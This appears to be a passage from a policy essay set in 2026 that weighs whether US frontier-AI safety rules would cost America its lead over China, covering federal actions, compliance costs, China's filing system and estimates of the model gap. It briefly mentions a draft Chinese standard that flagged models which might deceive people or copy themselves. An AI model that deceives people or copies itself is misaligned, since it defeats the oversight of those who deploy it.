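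Two weeks before the ceremony, Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026).

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). The two remarks are compatible if a guardrail is something light or voluntary. In May he had turned down a voluntary review for fear of losing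 ground to China, but by November he was open to some safeguards and treated competition with China as a limit on how strict they could be.

The Federal Trade Commission was meanwhile using powers it already had. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that month that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models. Fifteen months earlier, the White House's 2025 plan had ordered a review of the commission's Biden-era investigations in case they unduly burdened AI innovation, which the new investigation could also do.

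### One rival, opposite conclusions

| Federal action in 2026 | Applied to | Compulsory? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply-chain-risk label | Anthropic | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | Any developer of covered models | No |
| Commerce Department letter | Anthropic | Yes |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | No, by OpenAI's account |
| White House accord | Six companies | No |
| FTC subpoenas | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes |

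The industry-wide measures were optional, and the compulsory ones all targeted named companies. The administration justified all of these measures, except the FTC inquiry, on national security grounds. In May it cited the rivalry with China as a reason to spare every developer an optional review, and in June it cited that rivalry as a reason to order one developer to cut off its foreign customers.

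The administration accepted a delay for the sake of security when it was worried about a model, so it did not act on the race argument in its general form. Since June, the open question has been who decides on such delays and by what procedure.

One argument for deciding model by model is speed. Lutnick restricted Fable 5 within about a day of hearing of the problem, whereas McGuire recalls that Biden officials spent a year discussing the diffusion rule, which was only one part of AI policy. Models also change faster than regulations, so a threshold that makes sense this year may soon cover the wrong models. A temporary order ends once the concern has passed, while Sacks's permanent office would keep reviewing models that worry nobody. Mayer Brown considers the letter a use of available tools and notes that more precise controls could still follow. McGuire thinks the administration was right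 to change course but did so too chaotically.

Critics answer that companies can't plan for decisions like these. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School called it a "backdoor" one. A formal licensing system would at least have criteria and a right of appeal. Without them, officials can favor one company over another, and a company on bad terms with the White House has reason to fear they will. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach, and it did so less than three weeks later.

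Unpredictable restrictions can also slow America down in the race. A developer can plan for a 30-day review, but not for a letter that arrives late on a Friday and takes effect at once. McGuire worries that investors, who are paying for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing equipment, will hesitate if they think any strong new model might be restricted in the same way. Both companies that the government restricted in June asked for a more predictable approach. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

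Contrary to the usual conclusion about China, McGuire wants much tighter controls on chips, so that the United States has a lead long enough to give up some of it in order to regulate well. He argues that good rules for frontier models take time to write, and that the first attempts may slow developers down by mistake. A country can accept those delays if it is far ahead of its rivals, but will end up improvising if it is level with them.

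## Would binding rules slow American developers more than Chinese ones?

The Trump administration shortened its voluntary review of new models from 90 days to 30 without estimating how long either version would delay developers. A rough estimate is possible, but it depends on how each kind of rule slows developers down.

Most obviously, complying with binding rules takes money and staff to write the documents, run the tests and answer the regulator's questions. A rich company can hire more lawyers, but few people know how to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, and a developer may want the same people for research.

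Waiting for approval is worse for a company in a hurry, because spending more can't make up the lost time. Legal uncertainty can also cause delay, since a company that doesn't know what a law requires may hold a product back or have to redo it. In an extreme case, the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter kept Fable 5 off the market for eighteen days without warning.

People and investors may also leave. Abiri cites a survey by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, in which 43% of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, though many people who consider moving never do. The risk looks small for American frontier developers, because a company that moved from California to Texas would still be subject to SB 53 if it kept operating in California. A move to the Persian Gulf would hurt the United States, but it would not by itself put China ahead.

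### Delayed releases and delayed research

A rule can delay a model's public release without delaying the developer's work on the next one. Such a delay matters most to people who measure the race by market share, since those who want to reach AGI first care most about training and internal use.

How long the 30-day and 90-day government reviews delay a release depends on when they start. Suppose a developer spends 45 days (an invented figure) testing a model after training it. If the review starts only when the developer has finished, it delays the release by its full length. If both start testing at the same time, the 30-day review adds no delay and the 90-day review adds 45 days. This assumes that officials find nothing to fix. Repairs would add to the delay, though a careful developer might have had to make them anyway.

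The test hardly delays research if employees can use the new model during it and the company's computers move on to the next training run. But the framework that the administration finished in August would limit employees' access during the 30 days. If the new model would speed up research by a share *s*, barring employees from it for *T* days sets research back by *T* × *s*/(1 + *s*) days. A 30-day bar would therefore delay research by about 3 days at a speedup of 10%, and by 10 days at a speedup of 50%.

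| | 30-day test | 90-day test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release delay, test run after the developer's own | 30 days | 90 days |
| Release delay, test run alongside it | None | 45 days |
| Research delay, employees can use the model | About none | About none |
| Research delay, employees barred, 10% speedup | 3 days | 8 days |
| Research delay, employees barred, 50% speedup | 10 days | 30 days |

Release delays need not add up from one model to the next. If a developer releases four models a year and tests each for 30 days while the next one trains, every model is 30 days late, including the fourth. But if the rule also bars employees from using each model during testing, the lost research time accumulates. If the models speed up research by 10%, four 30-day bars a year would set the developer back by about 11 days each year. The more useful AI becomes for AI research, the more it matters whether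 a testing rule lets employees keep using the model during testing.

### What compliance costs

There seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 counts costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections.

The closest estimates of the compliance work are for the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to require quarterly reports on frontier models, which never took effect. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, compares the official estimate of 333 hours with estimates from three chatbots. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140 for the first year. AEI concludes that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs, but chatbot estimates are weak evidence for this, and for this rule ChatGPT's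 was below the official figure. Even 1,140 hours is only about 29 weeks of work for one person.

SB 53 probably takes more work than that, since developers must publish a framework and follow it. The law prescribes no particular standards, as the California State Assembly noted in its analysis, so the amount of extra work depends on what a company already does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before California required them to.

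SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have cost developers more than SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists duties that the later law dropped. These included annual outside audits and a requirement to have safety measures in place before training began, including a way to shut the model down completely. Fines for a first violation would have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power. For a $1 billion training run, that could be $100 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

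*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites forecasts that the European Union's AI Act would add as much as 17% to the development costs of affected systems, or up to €400,000 for some of them. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats both numbers and traces the 17% to a 2021 estimate. At that time the act dealt mainly with "high-risk" uses such as hiring software, so the 17% doesn't measure what the EU's rules cost OpenAI. Lawmakers later added duties for developers of general-purpose models, and these are closer to SB 53's. All of these developers have to document their models, and those with the most powerful models also have to test them, secure them and report serious incidents.

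The effect of compliance costs also depends on whether they are a percentage or a fixed sum. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives $41 million as the cost of GPT-4's training run and quotes a 2024 forecast by Amodei that frontier models would soon cost about $1 billion to train, and the next generation about $10 billion. A €400,000 bill is roughly 1% of GPT-4's training cost and 0.05% of $1 billion. At 17%, the bill for a $1 billion model would be $170 million, but a training run that costs 24 times as much does not make documentation 24 times as expensive. Testing costs may grow faster than documentation costs, since more capable models need more elaborate tests.

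Fixed costs are hardest on small companies, but SB 53's revenue threshold spares them its heaviest duties.

### What Europe's privacy law did

The best evidence that regulation can hold back technology companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half. The GDPR covers any app with European users, wherever it was made, so the study had no good comparison group of unaffected apps, and other changes in the store could explain part of the drop.

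In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in EU and American ventures before and after the law took effect. EU ventures got fewer and smaller deals relative to American ones. In an early version of the paper, they estimated the fall in the number of weekly deals at about 18%. The study covers only the short run, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law.

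These effects are large, and critics of the race argument shouldn't dismiss them. But the GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which many apps' whole business depends on, and it applies to companies of almost every size. A duty to publish a risk framework applies to only a handful of companies and doesn't restrict anything a frontier developer needs for training. The GDPR results are more relevant to strict limits on training data, or to a broad law like Colorado's 2024 act, which would have covered small software companies.

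Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that digital regulation is not the main reason Europe has so few technology giants. She accepts that such rules impose real costs, especially on smaller firms, but gives more weight to other causes. Europe's capital markets are shallow and split along national lines, so growing companies struggle to raise money at home. Harsh bankruptcy laws make founders afraid to fail. Restrictive immigration policies keep out the kind of skilled foreigners who founded or staffed many American companies, and rigid labor laws make it harder for companies to change course.

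The timing supports her argument. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant when the GDPR took effect, so the law cannot explain how Europe fell behind in the first place. Her argument also suggests the United States would keep most of its advantages under stricter rules, because those advantages come from its investors, universities and immigrants.

But Bradford is explaining a gap that opened between two economies over decades, while the race argument concerns a gap of months between a few companies. Even if rules were only a minor cause of Europe's weakness in technology, a rule could still delay OpenAI by six weeks.

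### Can rules make developers faster?

Some economists think strict rules can help the companies that have to follow them. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental standards push companies to find better methods, and that the savings can cover part of the cost of complying or even exceed the full cost. The weak version of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, is only that regulation leads to some innovation, while the strong version is that the regulated company gains more than it spends on complying.

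The weak version has better support. Abiri cites a research review in which Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. He also cites a meta-analysis by Cohen and Tubb as confirmation that such rules "consistently drive innovation". Even if they do, the innovation may be in pollution control, and a regulated company may still have been better off without the rule.

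The weak version of Porter's hypothesis predicts that safety rules for AI would produce better tests, security and ways to monitor models. Better security might protect the American lead by making theft harder. There is less reason to expect the rules to speed up the training of more capable models. The savings Porter describes can also take years, whereas supporters of the race argument worry about the next few months.

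Much of Abiri's other evidence does not fully support his conclusion that rules can speed companies up. He reports that IBM cut the time it needed to clear data from outside suppliers by 58% after adopting standards for recording where data comes from, but the figure is IBM's own and the standards were not legally required. He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main catalyst for growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, not AI. In a model he cites, strict AI rules can be the best choice when foreign competition is intense, but that means best for consumers, which is not necessarily what keeps developers fastest.

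His example of Britain's "regulatory sandbox" for financial companies is better. The sandbox lets companies test new products under the regulator's supervision, and it cut the time to authorization by 40%. Companies that completed the tests also attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator had picked them, and weak companies were less likely to finish, so some of that difference probably reflects who took part. Even in the sandbox, though, companies had to wait for authorization, which most American AI developers today don't need.

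Similarly, after Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees to pay for reviews, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Staff and deadlines can therefore cut a delay by more than half, but a ten-month wait would still be very long in AI.

Abiri acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. But clear AI rules might save developers some time by sparing them improvised orders like the June letter, in which case *d* could be slightly negative. Nobody has measured such a saving for a frontier developer.

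### What China requires

China had been regulating chatbots for a year and a half when Sacks dismissed the idea that China would burden its own developers. Since March 2022, its rules for recommendation algorithms had made companies file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) within ten working days of launching a service. In July 2023 it issued binding measures for generative AI, which require providers to make sure their chatbots reflect "core socialist values". Providers must also carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC if their service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice covers nearly every public chatbot.

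Experts disagree about whether filing amounts to a license. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes it as registration, while the policy researcher Matt Sheehan says regulators used it as a licensing system by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk based partly on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise explains why both views are plausible. China has two filings. The older one, for algorithms, is largely a formality. For the newer one, a company gives officials test accounts before launch. The officials may ask for several rounds of changes and can keep the product offline until they are satisfied, so this filing is in effect a license.

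ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a filing that includes a safety report of more than 100 pages, a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of tens of thousands of test questions. Vendors offered to handle the filing for ¥15,000 to ¥80,000, or about $2,000 to $11,000. Review typically takes two to five months, and a company whose application fails may wait up to a year. The author doubts that this seriously inconveniences large developers, but a start-up could run out of money while waiting. Some cities subsidize companies that have filed.

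The best-known delay involved ERNIE Bot, a chatbot that Baidu unveiled in March 2023 but could not open to the general public until August 31, about five and a half months later. Abiri attributes the wait to the mandatory security assessment, but that explains only part of it. The generative AI measures did not take effect until mid-August, so Baidu spent most of that time waiting for the government to settle its rules. Approvals came quickly after that, and eleven companies had them by September 4.

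During the delay, Baidu's waiting list for ERNIE grew to about 1.2 million before the company stopped giving figures, according to The National's *Baidu's ChatGPT-like Ernie bot leads public release of generative AI apps* (2023). Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023) reports that Baidu was also building ERNIE into its search engine and other products. Baidu lost months of public use, but there is no sign that it stopped research.

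Filing has since become routine. China had 64 filed services in December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by October 31, 2026, with another 955 applications registered because they use a model that has already been filed (Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The CAC accepted 133 services in September and October, nearly twice the average pace of 2025. The government publishes only successful filings, so the totals do not show how many companies gave up or are still waiting. Officials in Beijing said in February that they had cut the average filing time there to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced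 to 2 months*, 2026).

China added more rules in 2025 and 2026. Since September 2025, companies have had to put visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden markers in the files. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) names the labeling rules as a main reason enforcement intensified in 2026. In the first phase of one campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) acted against more than 14,000 AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

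China's rules on chatbots that imitate human companions came into force in July 2026. They require a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and once a service passes a million registered users, according to the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says that regulators softened several requirements in the final version but strengthened protections for children.

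### Do China's rules reach frontier work?

Supporters of the race argument can reply, with good reason, that these rules are mainly about censorship. The technical standard behind the filings lists 31 risks and applies its most rigorous tests to politically sensitive content, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. An early version also had a passage telling developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but the draft of the national standard left it out. Companies had a say in the final text. A translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists the developers 01.AI and MiniMax among the organizations credited with drafting it.

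ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft the standard, has said China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. Filing also begins when a company offers a service to the public. Models used only for internal research are generally exempt, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* from AppInChina, which sells filing services. A Chinese developer can therefore train its next model, and use it to help with research, while it waits for permission to launch the last one.

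Officials also apply the rules flexibly. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to simplify filing and lower companies' costs. Flexibility can also hurt developers. Lawyers told Bit Wise that procedures kept changing and differed between companies.

China is paying more attention to frontier risks, though so far mostly through guidance. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warned that open models could help criminals train malicious ones, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the proposed countermeasures unsatisfying. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* records a third version in September 2026, and reported that month that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI in biology. A talk titled *AI Policy in China* points out that regulators already have the power to test models before launch, so they could use the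 filing system to address such risks if they became worried enough.

China's rules probably delay public launches more than California's do, but they do little to slow frontier research. They show that a country can require approval for public chatbots and still have strong developers. An American rule could still slow American developers, though, because the rules China already has do not reduce *d*.

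### How large is the relative delay?

The estimates below assume that China does not respond and that tests find nothing to fix. They are per model, except those for reports and audits, which are per year. The research column is the better guide to *d* for someone worried about AGI, and the release column for someone worried about market share.

| Type of rule | Delay to public release | Delay to research |
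| --- | --- | --- |
| Published frameworks and incident reports | 0–1 week | 0–3 days |
| Outside audits once or twice a year | 0–2 weeks | 0–1 week |
| 30-day government test | 0–30 days | 0–10 days |
| 90-day government test | 45–90 days | 0–30 days |
| License before release, with no deadline | 2–6 months | 0–2 months |
| License before training | 2–10 months | 2–10 months |

Reports can take hundreds of hours, but developers can do nearly all of the work without delaying a model. The range for audits is mostly a guess because mandatory audits of frontier developers are so new. The ranges for government tests come from the worked example, with speedups of up to 50%.

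China's reviews are the closest real example of a license before release. They typically take two to five months, and ERNIE Bot's took nearly six. Such a wait would delay research by two months only if it lasted six months and employees could not use a model that would have made them 50% faster. A license before training, by contrast, would prevent developers from starting the next model until officials agreed. The upper estimate of ten months for that wait comes from drug approval, and an understaffed agency could take longer.

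Liability doesn't fit in the table because it imposes no waiting period. A developer might lose no time, or might hold back a model for months because it fears a lawsuit.

OpenAI's point that state laws are harder to enforce against Chinese companies affects these numbers less than it seems to. Legally, SB 53 could cover a Chinese developer as large as Alibaba, because its revenue threshold is not limited to sales in California. But even if Chinese developers ignored the law completely, *d* would equal the delay to American developers, which for SB 53 is probably a few days.

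A matching Chinese rule could bring *d* close to zero even for a 90-day test. Without one, the race argument is a serious objection to open-ended licensing, especially if the license is required before training. It is a much weaker objection to the states' frontier laws, including the Illinois audit requirement, which the governor signed in July 2026.

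## How large is the American lead, and how long does a lead last?

In late 2026, the best publicly available American models were about three to seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, depending on the test. A reporting rule that delays research by a few days would shorten that lead only slightly, but a long wait for a license could erase most of it.

### The gap in months

On December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 93 days behind the American frontier. He counted the days since a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) first matched Kimi's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. A gap measured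 this way grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so any single estimate depends partly on when it is made.

The research group Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI reports an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between Chinese and American models because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, though it could overstate the gap if a Chinese company keeps its best model closed.

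The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI (2026), measured a larger gap in the spring. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, level with GPT-5.2 from the previous December. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind.

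Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks hacking ability separately. In July it estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released from January to September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a slightly larger gap for GLM-5.3 in the fall. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the October model had matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks.

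| Estimate | Chinese or open model | What the tests cover | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months on December 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models of 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 4–5 months at release |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months at release |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
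| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months at release |

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's tests but only about two months behind on DeepSeek's own. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an Artificial Analysis index, puts it 2.2 months behind. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. Developers can train for public tests, or the questions can leak into their training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8–10 months on private ones and 4–6 months on public ones.

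Easy tests also hide differences between models. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, too close to the maximum for a large gap to show. But on CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

To combine such results, CAISI borrows a method from school testing. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

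p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

The method then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The last step is to look up when an American model first scored around 800. The method's weakness is that it reduces ability to a single number, even though a model can be closer to the frontier in one skill than it is overall, as GLM-5.2 was in hacking.

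Preference votes, in which people choose the better of two answers, reward qualities that a user notices quickly. In July 2026, Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, overtook the leading American models in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as "all but erased". Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought the gap could shrink to weeks.

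A week after Kimi K3's release, American and British officials published hacking tests with very different results. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model failed to run its own code on the target in all 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws. The best American models succeeded in 20 of the 41 on average.

Stanford's often-quoted figures from early 2025 came from preference votes too. Abiri relies on them when he writes that the gap between American and Chinese systems collapsed from nine to two percent in 13 months. These are percentages of a rating, and they don't convert into months. If the top model has a rating of 1,400, a two percent gap is 28 points, so voters prefer the top model about 54% of the time. In April 2026 Stanford said the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). CAISI published its eight-month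 estimate two weeks later.

A gap in points can also jump when the test changes. In October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the top American model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By December 8, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Artificial Analysis had by then raised the weight of non-public questions to 60%. But Huxiu attributes some of the widening to real progress, since the top American score rose by seven points in little more than a month, while the top Chinese score rose by one.

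None of these measures covers unreleased models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic did hold back Mythos Preview. Chinese companies may have unreleased models as well. Outsiders can't measure the gap between the two countries' unreleased models, which is the gap that matters to anyone worried about AI speeding up AI research.

### What closes a gap

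Diffusion is the spread of a capability to rivals, who can sometimes reproduce it knowing only that it is possible. OpenAI had not explained how it trained its reasoning model o1, but DeepSeek roughly matched o1 with R1. DeepSeek also published its own method, which American companies could then use.

Open weights let a rival study and build on a finished model. This probably helps Chinese developers less than it used to, because they now make the best open models themselves. Raschka's measure puts the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

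Developers also learn to train models with less computing. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 with a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-4 two years earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking is far more capable than GPT-4. xAI's Grok 4, which came out four months before Kimi K2 Thinking, scored only slightly higher than it, although xAI may have used about 120 times as much computing as Moonshot. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative. A follower can also skip many of the experiments that failed for the leader.

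A developer can also train its model on a rival model's answers to large numbers of questions, which is called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's poor hacking results. This is plausible, because American companies block many hacking requests and a rival can't copy answers that a model refuses to give. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that a crackdown on distillation, together with export controls, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

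Stealing a model's weights closes the gap for that model only, because the thief does not learn how to build the next one. Hiring a rival's researchers can provide that knowledge, because they bring it with them. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the flow of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89%, which makes it easier for other countries to keep their own researchers.

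Any particular American ability therefore stays exclusive for only a few months. In June 2026, Chris McGuire, the former official who wants tighter chip controls, told Schneider that open models might catch up with Mythos in about eight months. In AISI's December tests, an open model had matched Mythos 5 within five months.

Such advantages disappear quickly, as Abiri argues, but American developers have stayed in front since 2023 by releasing better models before their rivals caught up. They have to keep doing this to hold the lead, which is why supporters of the race argument worry about delays.

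### What keeps a gap open

Computing power is the largest American advantage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Developers need chips to train models, try out ideas, serve customers and run AI agents. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American developer has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has.

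American companies also have more money. The Next Web reports that private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it leaves out Chinese state funding and what large companies spend from their own profits.

A popular product brings in both revenue and data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers could pull ahead by continuously training their models on user feedback. A company that gives its weights away mostly doesn't see that feedback.

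These advantages have not widened the lead so far. American developers have about seven times China's computing power, but their lead has remained a matter of months. For open models, the gap was nearly ten months at the end of 2024 and has been smaller in 2026.

### Could a small lead grow?

The strongest case for a lasting lead is that AI agents may soon do most AI research, which would make it unlike anything in that record. The developer with the best agents would then improve fastest, use that gain to build better agents, and pull further ahead. More chips would mean more agents and more experiments. The leader could also keep its best models private so that rivals couldn't distill them. On this view, a four-month lead at the right moment could decide the contest.

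Faster research widens the gap in ability between America and China, but it does not by itself lengthen America's lead in time. Let *g* be the number of months of progress, at today's pace, that America makes in one calendar month. If China follows the same path *L* months later, it stays *L* months behind, but the gap in ability is roughly *g* × *L* months of today's progress. With a four-month lead, that gap is 4 months of today's progress when *g* is 1 and 20 months when *g* is 5. For the lead to grow, China's research must speed up less than America's, which is plausible because China is short of chips.

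Evidence from 2026 shows that AI already does a substantial part of the research. Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1%, according to Huxiu. If that work took no human time, staff would only have the remaining 74% to do, and the company could go at most about 35% faster (1/0.74). In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

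Agents are much worse at coming up with new ideas. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a broader test in which six models tried 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and conclude that AI can't yet automate those jobs.

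The forecast that the lead will compound is reasonable, but the measurements do not yet confirm it. AISI found in December that the gap in hacking ability had "broadly held". The recent widening that Huxiu describes could be an early sign of compounding, or it could disappear with the next Chinese release.

### Chip sales as a test of priorities

If computing power decides whether a lead grows, a government that prioritizes the lead should be very reluctant to let companies sell advanced chips to China. The Trump administration restricted these sales at first. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits.

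The administration reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December 2025 Trump said he would also let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20. The Commerce Department changed its rules to match in January 2026, but continued to bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

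Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology while withholding the best chips. Sacks argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which could use the profits to build better chips. These are serious reasons, and Beijing seemed to think so too, since it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

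Still, the sales are hard to reconcile with making the technical lead the priority. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they raised Chinese developers' computing power by 20%. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the AI computing power added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 20% increase equals about 2.4 months of growth. If computing power accounts for half of all progress in AI, the sales would move China forward by about 1.2 months, or 36 days. The previous section's estimate for published frameworks and incident reports was at most three days of research.

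The chip sales make more sense if winning means having the world run on American technology, but by that measure a short delay to a new model hardly matters. Under either definition, the administration was inconsistent in approving the sales while opposing light safety rules for fear of China.

Smuggling also erodes the American lead. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At an assumed $40,000 each, that is 75,000 chips. By comparison, Huxiu's figures imply that DeepSeek has the equivalent of fewer than 50,000 B300s, though the smuggled chips were probably less powerful than B300s. Stopping this trade would protect the lead without slowing American research.

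### What a month of delay costs

If Chinese developers stay close mainly by copying, a delay in America eventually delays them too. If half of their progress depends on American models and methods, a rule that sets American research back by a month would eventually shorten the lead by only about half a month.

If leads compound, a delay takes more off the lead as time passes. If the lead grows by 5% a month, which is another invented figure, each day lost at the start becomes 3.2 days lost after two years. The table applies both assumptions to two kinds of rule and to the chip sales. The sales help China directly, so they reduce the lead by the full amount even if China copies.

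| Setback today | Lead lost if China copies half | Lead lost after two years if leads compound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published frameworks and incident reports: 3 days | 1.5 days | 10 days |
| 90-day test with employees barred from the model: 30 days | 15 days | 97 days |
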